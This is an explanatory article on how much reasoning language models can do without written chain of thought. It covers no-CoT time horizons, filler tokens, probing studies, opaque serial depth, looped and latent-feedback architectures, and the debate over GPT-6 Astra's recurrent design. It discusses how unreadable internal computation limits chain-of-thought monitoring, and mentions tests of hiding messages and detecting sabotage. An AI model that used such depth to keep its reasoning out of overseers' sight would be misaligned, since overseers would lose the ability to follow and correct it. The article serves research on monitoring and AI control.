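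The choice of problems matters as much as the timing. Without a chain of thought, Opus 4.5 correctly answered 80 to 90 per cent of problems from well-known collections, including past AIME problems, and its success rate did not depend on their difficulty. That suggests it had memorised answers. Greenblatt therefore assembled 907 mostly easy problems from less familiar sources, such as Hungarian school competitions. The success rate on these fell smoothly as difficulty rose.

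### From GPT-2 to GPT-5.5

*Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (Ward, Gould, Woodruff and colleagues, June 2026) extended the method to 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), and to 43 benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions. The benchmarks cover mathematics, coding, factual knowledge, software tool use, and safety-related subjects such as hiding messages in text. The human times assume that people have a calculator, pencil and paper. Some of these times came from existing records or small trials, and Claude Opus 4.7 estimated the rest.

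GPT-5.5 had a horizon of about three minutes. The horizon had doubled every 373 days since 2019 (95 per cent confidence interval 167 to 691 days), and the doubling time in individual subject areas ranged from 246 to 387 days. METR had found a doubling time of 182 days on software tasks for models allowed to reason in writing. The two trends rose together until GPT-4 and then separated, because most later gains came from written reasoning.

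A second measure replaces human time with the length of another model's reasoning. OpenAI's o3-mini attempted each question eight times, and Ward and colleagues measured the question's length by the fewest reasoning tokens o3-mini used in a successful attempt. GPT-5.5 answered half of the questions correctly at a length of about 1,500 o3-mini tokens, and this figure had doubled every 437 days. This measure doesn't require guessing how long people would take, but it depends on how wordy o3-mini is.

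The estimates could understate ability, because models trained to reason at length may do badly when they have to answer in an unfamiliar way. They could also overstate reasoning, since some questions mainly test recall. Ward and colleagues projected a horizon of about seven minutes by 2028 and 25 minutes by 2030.

### The jump with GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra three months later. The UK's AI Security Institute measured its horizon at 30.9 minutes on competition mathematics, up from 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). That is a little over three doublings, which would have taken more than three years at the earlier rate. The institute had little time for testing and warned that the figure might be inflated if Astra's training data included similar problems.

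A test on a wider range of tasks also showed a large increase, but its size is uncertain. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026) used 37 of the benchmarks from Ward and colleagues, 31 of them with short answers. Astra scored at least 98 per cent on ten of the 37, and few of the remaining questions take people very long. Because there were so few failures on long tasks, the fitted curve for short answers put the horizon at 2.5 hours. The researchers did not believe this figure, so they added ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would fail them all. The estimate fell to 19 minutes, with a confidence interval of 8 minutes to an hour.

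One reader objected that the original curve does not predict total failure on long tasks. The researchers replied that the curve is uninformative when a model has mastered so many benchmarks, and that Astra does badly even on some short puzzles. The estimate depends heavily on the assumption. It is 43 minutes with three imaginary benchmarks of 4, 8 and 16 hours, and 9 minutes if one instead removes the benchmarks Astra has mastered. The researchers' best guess is 15 to 40 minutes.

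Even on the 19-minute estimate, Astra's success rate declines very gradually as tasks get longer. The fitted b is about 0.55, so Astra should get 80 per cent of 1.5-minute tasks right and 22 per cent of three-hour ones.

Accuracy on individual benchmarks, given here in per cent, needs no human times or imaginary tasks.

| Task | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Chains of lookups | 63 | 100 |
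| Causal reasoning | 44 | 100 |
| Chess puzzles | 34 | 78 |
| Competition mathematics | 39 | 77 |
| Tower of London, a planning puzzle | 37 | 70 |
| Sudoku | 25 | 31 |
| KenKen, an arithmetic grid puzzle | 3 | 15 |

Astra received a different prompt, which told it to answer from immediate recall, but that is unlikely to explain gaps of 40 points. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* also reports that Astra's horizon varied by subject. It was 15 seconds on KenKen, 24 minutes on competition mathematics and 2.6 hours on spotting sabotage in records of an AI agent's actions, so a single overall figure depends a good deal on the mix of tasks.

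Astra also differs from earlier models in using recurrent depth, the repeated layers of a looped transformer, though OpenAI's researchers say they limited the looping (Fortune, 2026). The test results alone can't separate the effect of the looping from that of better training.

Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, is harder for outsiders to test without written reasoning. Its API returns an error if a user explicitly turns thinking off, according to 3h4x's *Claude Fable 5* (2026).

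### Counting to 300 before the answer

Some recent models do better when filler tokens follow the question. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Greenblatt (2025) gave Opus 4.5 the 907 mathematics problems, each followed by the numbers from 1 to 300, and accuracy rose from 45 to 51 per cent. Rows of dots, meaningless Latin text, and stating the problem five times worked about as well. Repetition may also have a separate benefit, because in a decoder the beginning of the first copy cannot draw on the end of the problem, but the second copy can draw on all of it.

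The gain might have come from the prompt's promise of extra space rather than from the filler itself. The promise could suggest that the questioner expects a correct answer, and language models are sensitive to such hints. When a reader raised this possibility, Greenblatt tested the promise and the filler separately.

| Prompt for Opus 4.5 | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No filler | 45.2% |
| Filler promised but left out | 45.8% |
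| Filler included without explanation | 50.4% |
| Filler included and described as a distraction | 51.1% |
| Filler included and described as extra space | 51.1% |

The promise alone had almost no effect, so at least for this model the improvement comes from the tokens themselves. This agrees with the theory of filler tokens, although the theory doesn't explain how models learned to use the extra positions. GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 3.5 showed no measurable improvement from filler on the same problems.

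Filler may help only with arithmetic. On generated arithmetic expressions, counting to 100 raised Opus 4.5's score from 47 to 59 per cent, and many of the competition problems also involve arithmetic. Greenblatt could not tell whether filler helped with anything else. Addition and multiplication both have constant-depth circuits, so extra positions could plausibly speed them up.

Filler can also lower scores. With filler, Gemini 3 Pro gained seven points on the competition problems but fell from 53 to 32 per cent on the arithmetic. Astra's score on competition mathematics rose 12 points from 77 per cent when the prompt included a count to 500, but its score on numerical questions about strategic scheming fell 14 points with a count to ten.

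### Probing for plans in a chain of thought

Open models allow a more direct test because researchers can read their vectors. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the vector at each token of a chain of thought to predict the next eight tokens, the chain's total length and the final answer. They used a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 that they had trained on the study's 12 tasks.

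One of these was parity, which here means whether a given digit appears an even or odd number of times in a list. The models counted the digits one by one. The table gives the average probability that the probe assigned to the correct answer, where 0.5 is what guessing would give.

| Point in the chain | Trained Qwen2.5 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| Two digits left to count | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| One digit left | 0.51 | 0.51 |
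| All digits counted | 0.97 | 0.94 |

The probe could read the answer only when the count was complete. In another task, where the models had to decide whether two points lay on the same cycle of a graph, the probe succeeded only after the chain had traced a whole path or cycle. Predictions of upcoming tokens got worse the further ahead the tokens were, and predictions of the chain's length were poor on most tasks. Length predictions were good for parity, but the probe could have relied on the length of the question, since a longer list needs a longer count.

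On general knowledge questions, by contrast, the probe often detected a hint of the answer within the first few tokens. Xu, Yu and colleagues interpret this as a rough impression based on familiar patterns, because these early predictions were less accurate than the full chain and, on almost all tasks, less accurate than the model's own immediate answers.

The short planning horizon found in the study is good evidence about how these models reason when they can write, but much weaker evidence about how far they could look ahead if they had to answer immediately. A model that is about to write out every step doesn't need to work out the result in advance. And if a model can answer more questions immediately than a probe can read from its early vectors, the probe is missing part of what the model can compute. On parity and the cycle task, though, immediate answers were also close to guessing.

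### Why minutes do not convert into steps

Opus 4.5 estimated that two problems would each take a student three to four minutes, but they can require quite different computations. The first asks how many ways the police can handcuff an octopus's eight tentacles in pairs. A person might reason that the first tentacle has seven possible partners, the next free one has five and the next has three, which gives 7 × 5 × 3 = 105. A model that has seen many counting problems may recognise the pattern and recall the product. The second problem asks how many three-digit palindromes are multiples of 11. There are only 90 three-digit palindromes, and a network could in principle test them all at once. Neither problem requires a long sequence of dependent steps. Opus 4.5 got the first right and the second wrong, so a failure doesn't establish that a problem was too deep.

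Experiments with filler tokens are evidence of the same gap. Greenblatt calculated that repeating the problem lengthens the time horizon of capable models by a factor of about 1.3, and that filler tokens lengthen it equally in the best of these models. Neither method adds layers, so the longer horizon comes from parallel computation.

The token-based measure also doesn't give the number of sequential steps a problem requires. If each of o3-mini's 1,500 tokens were a necessary step that depended on the one before, GPT-5.5 would have to do the equivalent of 1,500 successive passes in one, which no network with dozens or even hundreds of layers could do. Many of the tokens must therefore be restatements, checks, or work that GPT-5.5 can do in parallel or replace with recall.

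A task can also require many steps even if a person can do it quickly. Rohan Subramani (2026) asked Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol questions that require several facts in succession. To answer the simplest version of one question, a model has to identify the inventor that Belgrade's airport is named after, count the letters in the surname, and name the chemical element whose atomic number equals that count. Harder versions replace part of the question with a description, so the model first has to work out what the description refers to.

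| How the question identifies Belgrade | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| By name | 100% | 30% |
| As the capital farthest down the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, with the Danube as the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, with Ulm as Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

Einstein's birthplace is well known, so the last drop probably comes from the additional step rather than missing knowledge. Subramani thinks people who know the facts could answer any of these questions in under two minutes. Astra thus usually fails a two-minute question, despite a horizon of about half an hour on mathematics. GPT-5.4's trouble with star graphs beyond seven steps is similar, since tracing a single arm is tedious but doesn't take a person long.

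Astra's perfect score on chains of up to ten lookups is consistent with this, because path doubling covers ten links in four rounds if the prompt lists every link. Facts stored in the weights are harder to join this way. The network cannot look up the airport's name until it knows the city, unless it retrieves the airports of many cities at once or has learned the combination in training.

Subramani puts Astra's limit at roughly four or five successive facts and Sol's at two or three. The study is informal, with 24 questions and at least 20 attempts at each, and some of the facts are obscure. But it suggests that Astra can manage about twice as many dependent steps as Sol, while their mathematics horizons differ by a factor of almost nine.

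## Counting the serial steps in real models

A model's architecture limits how many dependent steps it can take in one forward pass, and anyone who knows the design can calculate that limit without running the model. Human minutes and reasoning tokens don't measure these steps. In March 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a standard way to calculate the limit. Their measure, opaque serial depth, is the length of the longest chain of computation that a system can run without passing through a step that people can read. An ordinary language model reads and writes text, so its longest unreadable chain is a single forward pass.

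### From layers to operations

Brown-Cohen and colleagues count serial steps by measuring the depth of a circuit whose wires carry numbers instead of bits. Counting layers would be simpler, but the definition of a layer is unclear. For example, a normalisation step, which rescales a vector, might be its own layer or part of another. Each gate in the circuit can add or multiply two numbers, take the larger or smaller of them, or apply a function such as ReLU to a single number. Adding n numbers takes log₂ n steps, rounded up, because the circuit adds them in pairs.

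Their simplest example is a network that takes in one number, passes it through two hidden layers of four units each, and outputs one number.

| Part of the network | Multiplying | Adding | ReLU | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Second hidden layer | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Output | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |

The depth is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. The network performs 24 multiplications, but those within a layer happen at the same time, so each layer adds only one multiplication step. Each unit in the second hidden layer adds four products, which takes two rounds of addition.

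A network's depth is defined as the depth of the shallowest polynomial-size circuit that computes the same function. Nobody has a practical way to find that circuit for a real model. But any circuit that computes the function gives an upper bound on the depth, and the network's own arithmetic is one such circuit.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated such bounds for Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google, at the longest input each model accepts.

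| Model | Layers | Upper bound on depth | Operations per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,490 | 173 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,206 | 183 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,754 | 182 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,662 | 188 |

These figures are upper bounds on elementary operations, not counts of reasoning steps. In the smallest model, 22 of the 26 layers attend only to the latest 512 tokens, and each of these layers has a depth of 169. Normalisation, which only rescales vectors, accounts for 82 of the 169 operations, attention for 57, the small network at each token for 28, and adding the results to the old vector for two. The four layers that attend to the whole input have a depth of 181 each, because they add over more tokens. Reading in the tokens and producing the output take another 48 operations. However large the total, the model has only 26 rounds of attention in which the computation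 at one token can use results computed at another.

The bounds also depend on how carefully someone arranges the circuit. Brown-Cohen and colleagues wrote a program that calculates depth from a model's code in seconds, while a calculation by hand can take hours. The program gives a depth of 5,728 for the smallest Gemma, 28 per cent more than the hand calculation, because it follows the code as written. For example, if the code adds six products and then adds a constant, the program counts an extra step for the constant, even though the constant could have been included in the original sum.

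They used the program to argue that mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many small networks, are probably shallower than ordinary ones. The program counted 4,096 serial steps for a mixture-of-experts model with 11 billion active weights, against 11,268 for the 12-billion-parameter Gemma. But the first model also had 28 layers instead of 48, narrower vectors and an input of only 512 tokens, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the experts.

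### A rule for readable steps

The measure depends on which steps count as readable, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues left that to the user's judgement. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) proposed a fixed rule in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*. Most of them work at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, which published an earlier version on its blog in September, two months before the paper.

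Under their rule, a step is readable if the model learned to produce it by imitating material that people understand, such as text, code or images. The step may output only tokens whose meaning comes from that early training, apart from a few markers with an agreed meaning. Developers may not later train the model to use the tokens as a code for another kind of data, or adjust its weights by passing error signals back through the tokens.

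Developers can apply this rule before they train a model, because it depends only on the model's design, the training method and how they plan to run it. But the rule then counts tokens as "readable" based on where they came from, even if nobody can follow them. A chain of thought that drifts into gibberish during later training still counts as readable, and the model's depth stays the same.

Sheffield and colleagues also changed the gates. Theirs can compute any function of two 32-bit numbers, provided the output is one 32-bit number, and a circuit may have at most 10^26 of them. For a standard transformer with L layers, vectors of length d and an input of S tokens, the depth is roughly

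L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17),

where the brackets mean rounding up. The logarithms come from sums over the entries of a vector and over the tokens of the input, and the 17 covers the remaining operations in a layer.

Take a model with 60 layers, vectors of length 8,192 and an input of 131,072 tokens. Since 8,192 is 2^13 and 131,072 is 2^17, the depth is

60 × (4 × 13 + 17 + 17) = 60 × 86 = 5,160.

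Doubling the input adds only 60 to this figure, and doubling the width adds 240, but doubling the number of layers doubles it.

Sheffield and colleagues found no depth above 17,000 among open models that reason in text, and they would be surprised if any closed model had more than twice that. Depth has grown slowly, roughly as the fourth root of the number of weights a model uses per token. They estimate that if the computation used to train frontier models keeps growing fivefold each year, depth will increase by about 22 per cent a year, doubling every three to four years.

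A higher depth doesn't always reflect a greater capacity for serial reasoning. Each of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 61 layers twice runs a procedure that repeatedly rescales a small table of 16 numbers. Each run adds about 100 to the depth, for a total of about 12,200, although the procedure has no learned weights and far too few numbers to support any reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues call this a flaw in their definition. Kimi-K3, another open model with an unusually high depth per layer, is a less clear case because it updates a running summary as it processes text, and this summary is part of the model's reasoning.

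A model can keep a running summary without adding one serial step per token. Mamba, a state-space model, usually updates its summary token by token, but a mathematically equivalent calculation can combine the updates in parallel, so its depth is only moderately greater than that of a comparable transformer. For a recurrent network whose updates can't be combined this way, Brown-Cohen and colleagues find that depth grows with the number of layers plus the number of tokens, because information can move up to the next layer or along to the next token, but never back down.

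### Why the two sets of figures are not comparable

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the smallest Gemma 3 model a depth of 4,490, while Sheffield and colleagues give it 1,954, because they count operations differently. For a layer that attends to 512 tokens, the first group counts 169 operations and the second counts 73.

Most of the gap comes from the gates. Multiplying two numbers by their weights, adding the products and applying ReLU takes three steps with the gates of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, but only one with a gate that can compute any function of two numbers. Gemma also stores numbers in 16 bits, so two fit into one 32-bit value, and the circuit can begin a sum with four numbers per gate instead of two. Sheffield and colleagues calculate most of the rescaling factors in parallel with the next multiplication, which removes many of the serial steps that normalisation would otherwise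 add.

The largest Gemma has a depth of about 5,300 by the Redwood formula. Its count of 11,662 uses a different unit, so comparing that count with the ceiling of 17,000 does not show that it is one of the deepest open models. Older estimates use yet another unit. One puts GPT-3 at about 400 serial operations, while the Redwood formula gives about 8,000, so the older estimate must count each whole matrix multiplication as a single step.

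The two papers also differ on which steps count as readable. In one design, the model passes on a blend of several likely tokens instead of choosing one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues would count the blend as readable because it consists of ordinary tokens and only a few of them matter in practice, but Sheffield and colleagues would not, because such blends don't occur in the text the model learned from. For a model that reasons through 1,000 blended steps, the choice of rule changes the depth by a factor of 1,000.

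### Loops and feedback that nobody can read

A looped transformer can in theory solve problems beyond the reach of any fixed number of layers, and its depth grows in proportion to the number of loops. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, trained a looped language model called Huginn with 3.5 billion weights. Two layers prepare the input, a block of four layers repeats r times, and two more layers produce the output, so the number of successive layers is

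2 + 4r + 2.

With 32 loops, the model applies 132 layers in sequence, though only eight are distinct. By the Redwood formula, an input of 4,096 tokens gives a depth of about 650 with one loop, 10,700 with 32 and 21,000 with 64. A small research model can exceed the ceiling of 17,000 for open models that reason in text by running more loops.

Whether the extra loops help depends on the task. On HellaSwag, which tests choosing a sensible ending for a short passage, Huginn came close to its best score after eight loops. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Huginn also wrote out its reasoning, and it solved none with one loop and about 42 per cent with 32 loops under the more lenient scoring method. On a set of science questions, the useful number of loops was about 8 to 12 when the prompt contained no solved examples and about 32 when it contained 25 or more. The model seems to use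 more loops when it has more information to combine.

Other developers have settled on fewer loops.

| Model | Distinct layers that repeat | Loops | Successive layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanbeige4.2-3B | 22 | 2 | 44 |
| Ouro-Thinking 2.6B | 48 | 4 | 192 |
| Huginn | 4 | 32 in typical use | 132, with 4 that don't repeat |

Sebastian Raschka, who writes about language model architecture, reports that Nanbeige's developers tried more than two loops, but the gains were small and training became slower and less stable. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) identifies two practical drawbacks of adding loops. Each loop adds a full pass through the shared block, and the model normally stores separate keys and values for each loop, so memory use also grows with the number of loops.

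Loops still end when the model outputs a token. Continuous latent reasoning goes further by using the final vector from one forward pass, instead of a token, as the next input. The best-known example is COCONUT, from researchers at Meta. The vectors have no fixed meaning in human language, so each step lengthens the unreadable chain by a whole forward pass.

*Full-bandwidth Transformer* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) builds the input for each new token from the token just written and the top layer's vector from the previous pass. The token gates the vector, determining how much of each number gets through. A result from the last layer can then return to the first without the model having to put it into words. *Attention Latent Feedback* (2026) adds more routes of this kind by letting every layer draw on the outputs of its own and deeper layers at the previous token.

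The table shows what these changes do to the 60-layer model with a depth of 5,160.

| Design | Longest unreadable chain | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer that reasons in text | One pass | 5,160 |
| All layers looped four times | Four passes | 20,640 |
| Continuous latent reasoning, 1,000 steps | 1,000 passes | About 5 million |
| Full-bandwidth feedback, 131,072 tokens | One pass per token | About 680 million |

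Wang and colleagues correctly point out that their feedback adds no serial depth to writing a text, which is consistent with the table. An ordinary model that writes 1,000 tokens also performs 1,000 passes in a row, but a readable token separates each pass from the next. The full-bandwidth model still writes tokens, but its vectors carry information from one pass to the next without going through them.

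A model's nominal depth can be far greater than the depth it uses. Wang and colleagues had a trained model write solutions to four mathematics problems, averaging 420 tokens. They then gave it the finished texts and tried to reconstruct its internal vectors with a few passes that each processed all tokens at once. Three passes reproduced the model's preferred next token at 99.88 per cent of positions, and after four the remaining error was close to what rounding alone would cause. Unreadable chains of computation longer than three or four passes therefore contributed almost nothing to these solutions, although the design allowed hundreds of passes.

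That result comes from one model with a billion weights, which was trained with at most three such passes and so had little opportunity to learn longer chains. Feedback still helped after instruction tuning, when a model trained on 200 billion tokens solved 67.9 per cent of the GSM8K problems with it and 64.5 per cent without it. Raschka notes that the experiments do not compare feedback with adding ordinary layers.

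### Shared caches

The depth of a looped model can also grow with the length of the text, even if the model performs only a few loops per token. Whether it does depends on the cache, which stores keys and values from earlier tokens for later tokens to read. If each loop has its own part of the cache, loop 1 of a new token reads only what loop 1 produced for the earlier tokens. Results then can't pass from a later loop to an earlier one, just as they can't pass from a higher layer to a lower one in an ordinary transformer.

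To save memory, Geiping and colleagues also tried a cache with a limited number of slots. With 16 slots, loop 17 overwrites what loop 1 stored. Loop 1 of the next token then reads a result that has already been through 16 loops. The model can process this result for 16 more loops and store it in the same slot for the following token. Over 1,000 tokens, this could build up a chain of about 16,000 loops, whatever the text contains. Sheffield and colleagues therefore treat a looped model with a shared cache as a far deeper system, whose depth grows in proportion to the number of tokens.

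Huginn could share its cache in this way without being trained to. Even with four slots, its score on a conversation test did not fall. Nobody has shown that it used the longer chains to reason, and training with separate caches does not reward a model for learning to do so. Nanbeige's developers also tested a shared cache, but it made their model worse, and they released the version with separate caches.

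### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

In early September 2026, shortly before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, *The Information* reported that the model used recurrent depth. The report alarmed several AI safety researchers. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model...* (Kahn, 2026) reports that many were less worried about Astra itself than about a precedent that other companies would follow and extend.

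Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied on social media within hours that the depth of the computation graph of OpenAI's current models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". A computation graph shows which operations depend on which, so its depth is a count of serial steps, much like the counts above. Pachocki added that chain-of-thought monitoring was becoming harder, but for reasons that did not depend on changes in architecture.

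The dispute has mixed together statements of quite different standing.

| Claim | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| The depth of Astra's computation graph is within a factor of two of GPT-4's | Pachocki's own words |
| Astra runs some of its layers repeatedly | *The Information*'s reporting; Pachocki's statement neither confirms nor denies it |
| OpenAI limited the looping to keep the model's reasoning legible | *The Information*'s reporting, and Kahn's paraphrase of OpenAI researchers |
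| Astra uses three or four loops | A guess by an outside commentator |
| OpenAI could raise the loop count after training | Unknown; the statement leaves this open |
| Astra's loops share a cache | Unknown; the statement leaves this open |

Kahn's paraphrase implies that Astra loops, because nobody would limit a technique they had not used. But Pachocki's quoted words refer only to depth. Raschka, who thinks it highly likely that Astra loops, observes that an ordinary network with twice as many layers would fit those words equally well. A few days later Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, wrote at length about Astra and monitoring without mentioning loops. He attributes part of the difficulty of monitoring to better pretraining, which has made models "much smarter even without using verbalized reasoning at all". In November, Sheffield and colleagues still wrote only that Astra may be a looped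 transformer.

Outsiders cannot convert the factor of two into an absolute depth, because OpenAI has never published GPT-4's architecture. Sheffield and colleagues recommend that companies with secret designs report depth as a multiple of a public model's depth, counting both the same way. They add that OpenAI's last models before Astra may have been somewhat shallower than GPT-4. In that case, Astra could be two or three times as deep as those models and still fit Pachocki's statement. At the usual pace of growth, such an increase would take three to six years. It would also match Subramani's informal finding that Astra can connect about twice as many successive facts as GPT-5.6 Sol, although better training could also explain that finding.

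*How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* collects the replies to Pachocki. Ryan Greenblatt, who also co-wrote the Redwood paper, welcomed the disclosure but said OpenAI might have set the loop count low for the release while keeping the ability to raise it with little or no further training. He asked whether a deeper setting was readily available and would make the model more capable, whether Astra's ability to reason without writing was above the trend, and whether the architecture made depth the natural thing to increase in future models.

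Huginn is evidence that such a dial can exist. Its developers varied the number of loops at random during training, with an average of 32, and the model still worked well with 64. But not every looped model has a useful dial. Claude Fable summarised the literature for the same article and found that some looped models become unpredictable when run with more loops than they were trained with. It also found that larger models tend to use fewer loops, with only two in Loopie, a 20-billion-weight model. The article's own guess of three or four loops for Astra is an inference from Pachocki's statement.

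The statement also doesn't specify whether the depth refers to one token or to a whole response. This makes no difference for a model with separate caches that passes only text from one token to the next. With a shared cache it would matter a lot, because a few loops per token could add up to a very long chain of serial steps.

### The case that looping is a minor change

Raschka thinks the alarm was misplaced. Raschka called looping "just a tiny architectural tweak" in a short note, then developed the argument in a longer article. A network that runs 22 layers twice performs the same number of successive operations as one with 44 separate layers, takes about as much computation per token, and needs as large a cache. It saves only the memory for the second set of weights. Before producing a token, both networks compute in vectors that people cannot read, so if the 44-layer network is acceptable,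 the looped one should be too.

A shorter chain of thought does not necessarily mean that a model has moved its reasoning from written text into internal computation. GPT-5.6 Luna uses 80 per cent more tokens than the larger GPT-5.6 Sol to reach similar results, and Raschka sees no reason to consider Sol much harder to interpret. A more capable model makes fewer mistakes, so it has less to correct in writing. Raschka credits Astra's strength mainly to better training methods and data.

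Measurements suggest that looping helps moderately. In experiments Raschka describes, looping barely changed how much information a model could store but improved its results on multi-step mathematics. Another study estimated that, with equal computation per token, looped models needed 7 to 18 per cent less training computation than ordinary models to perform equally well. Kahn cites much larger savings, of 50 to 90 per cent, without naming the studies.

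Raschka's comparison is sound for a fixed number of loops and separate caches. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* accepts that a looped model is no more worrying than an ordinary one of equal depth. But to double the depth of an ordinary model, developers have to train a new one with twice as many layers. With a looped model, they may be able to save compute by training with few loops, then use many more later. The article therefore considers a looped model with a depth of 10,000 operations much more likely to appear than an ordinary model that deep.

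### How low a useful limit has to be

Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, raised a more basic objection that also applies to ordinary transformers. Irving had asked experts in circuit complexity whether one can rely on a limit on depth, and reported that they agreed "you have to bound it very low" to gain much from it. Irving called a limit in the hundreds "a fake bound". *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*, which quotes this, takes the hundreds to mean layers, since existing models already perform thousands of elementary operations in sequence. The experts are unnamed and Irving gave only their conclusion, but the theory largely supports it.

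For inputs of realistic size, the number of layers in a large model is comparable to or larger than the logarithm of the input length. For a million tokens, log₂ n is about 20, and 60 layers is three times that. By Merrill and Sabharwal's formula, 60 layers are enough to find a route on any map of up to two million junctions. Known lower bounds don't establish a limit at this depth either, because the proven separations for circuits with threshold gates stop at depth two versus depth three. So no practical planning task has been proven impossible for a 60-layer network of reasonable size, and the same is true for 30 or 120 layers.

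Irving's objection is strongest against fixed thresholds. Fabien Roger, another AI safety researcher, has proposed that an AI relies mainly on text if no more than 100,000 serial operations separate one readable step from the next. If a pass through GPT-3 counts as 400 operations, a model could repeat that pass 250 times between readable steps and still meet this standard. GPT-3 has 96 layers, so the model would run through 24,000 successive layers, and no known result would justify calling that shallow.

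Small increases in depth may also matter. In tests of open models, having about 1.3 times as many layers was associated with double the time horizon without written reasoning. The researchers have limited confidence in that figure, and repeated layers may add less than new ones.

What the best possible circuits can do is a poor guide to what a trained network does. The route-finding construction for two million junctions needs about 10^19 padding tokens. Trained language models have struggled to trace paths of more than about seven steps in one pass, even with dozens of layers. A model with a depth of 5,000 operations may be unable to plan 20 steps ahead, but that would be because of its width and training, and it can't be inferred from depth alone.

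This leaves opaque serial depth with the narrower use of comparing designs. Sheffield and colleagues present it as a proxy, to be used alongside direct tests of what models can do without writing. It is a rough measure of small differences, as the misleading figure for DeepSeek-V4-Pro illustrates. But a 60-layer model looped four times and the same model with full-bandwidth feedback over a long text differ in opaque serial depth by a factor of more than 30,000, a gap that would be clear under any choice of gates.
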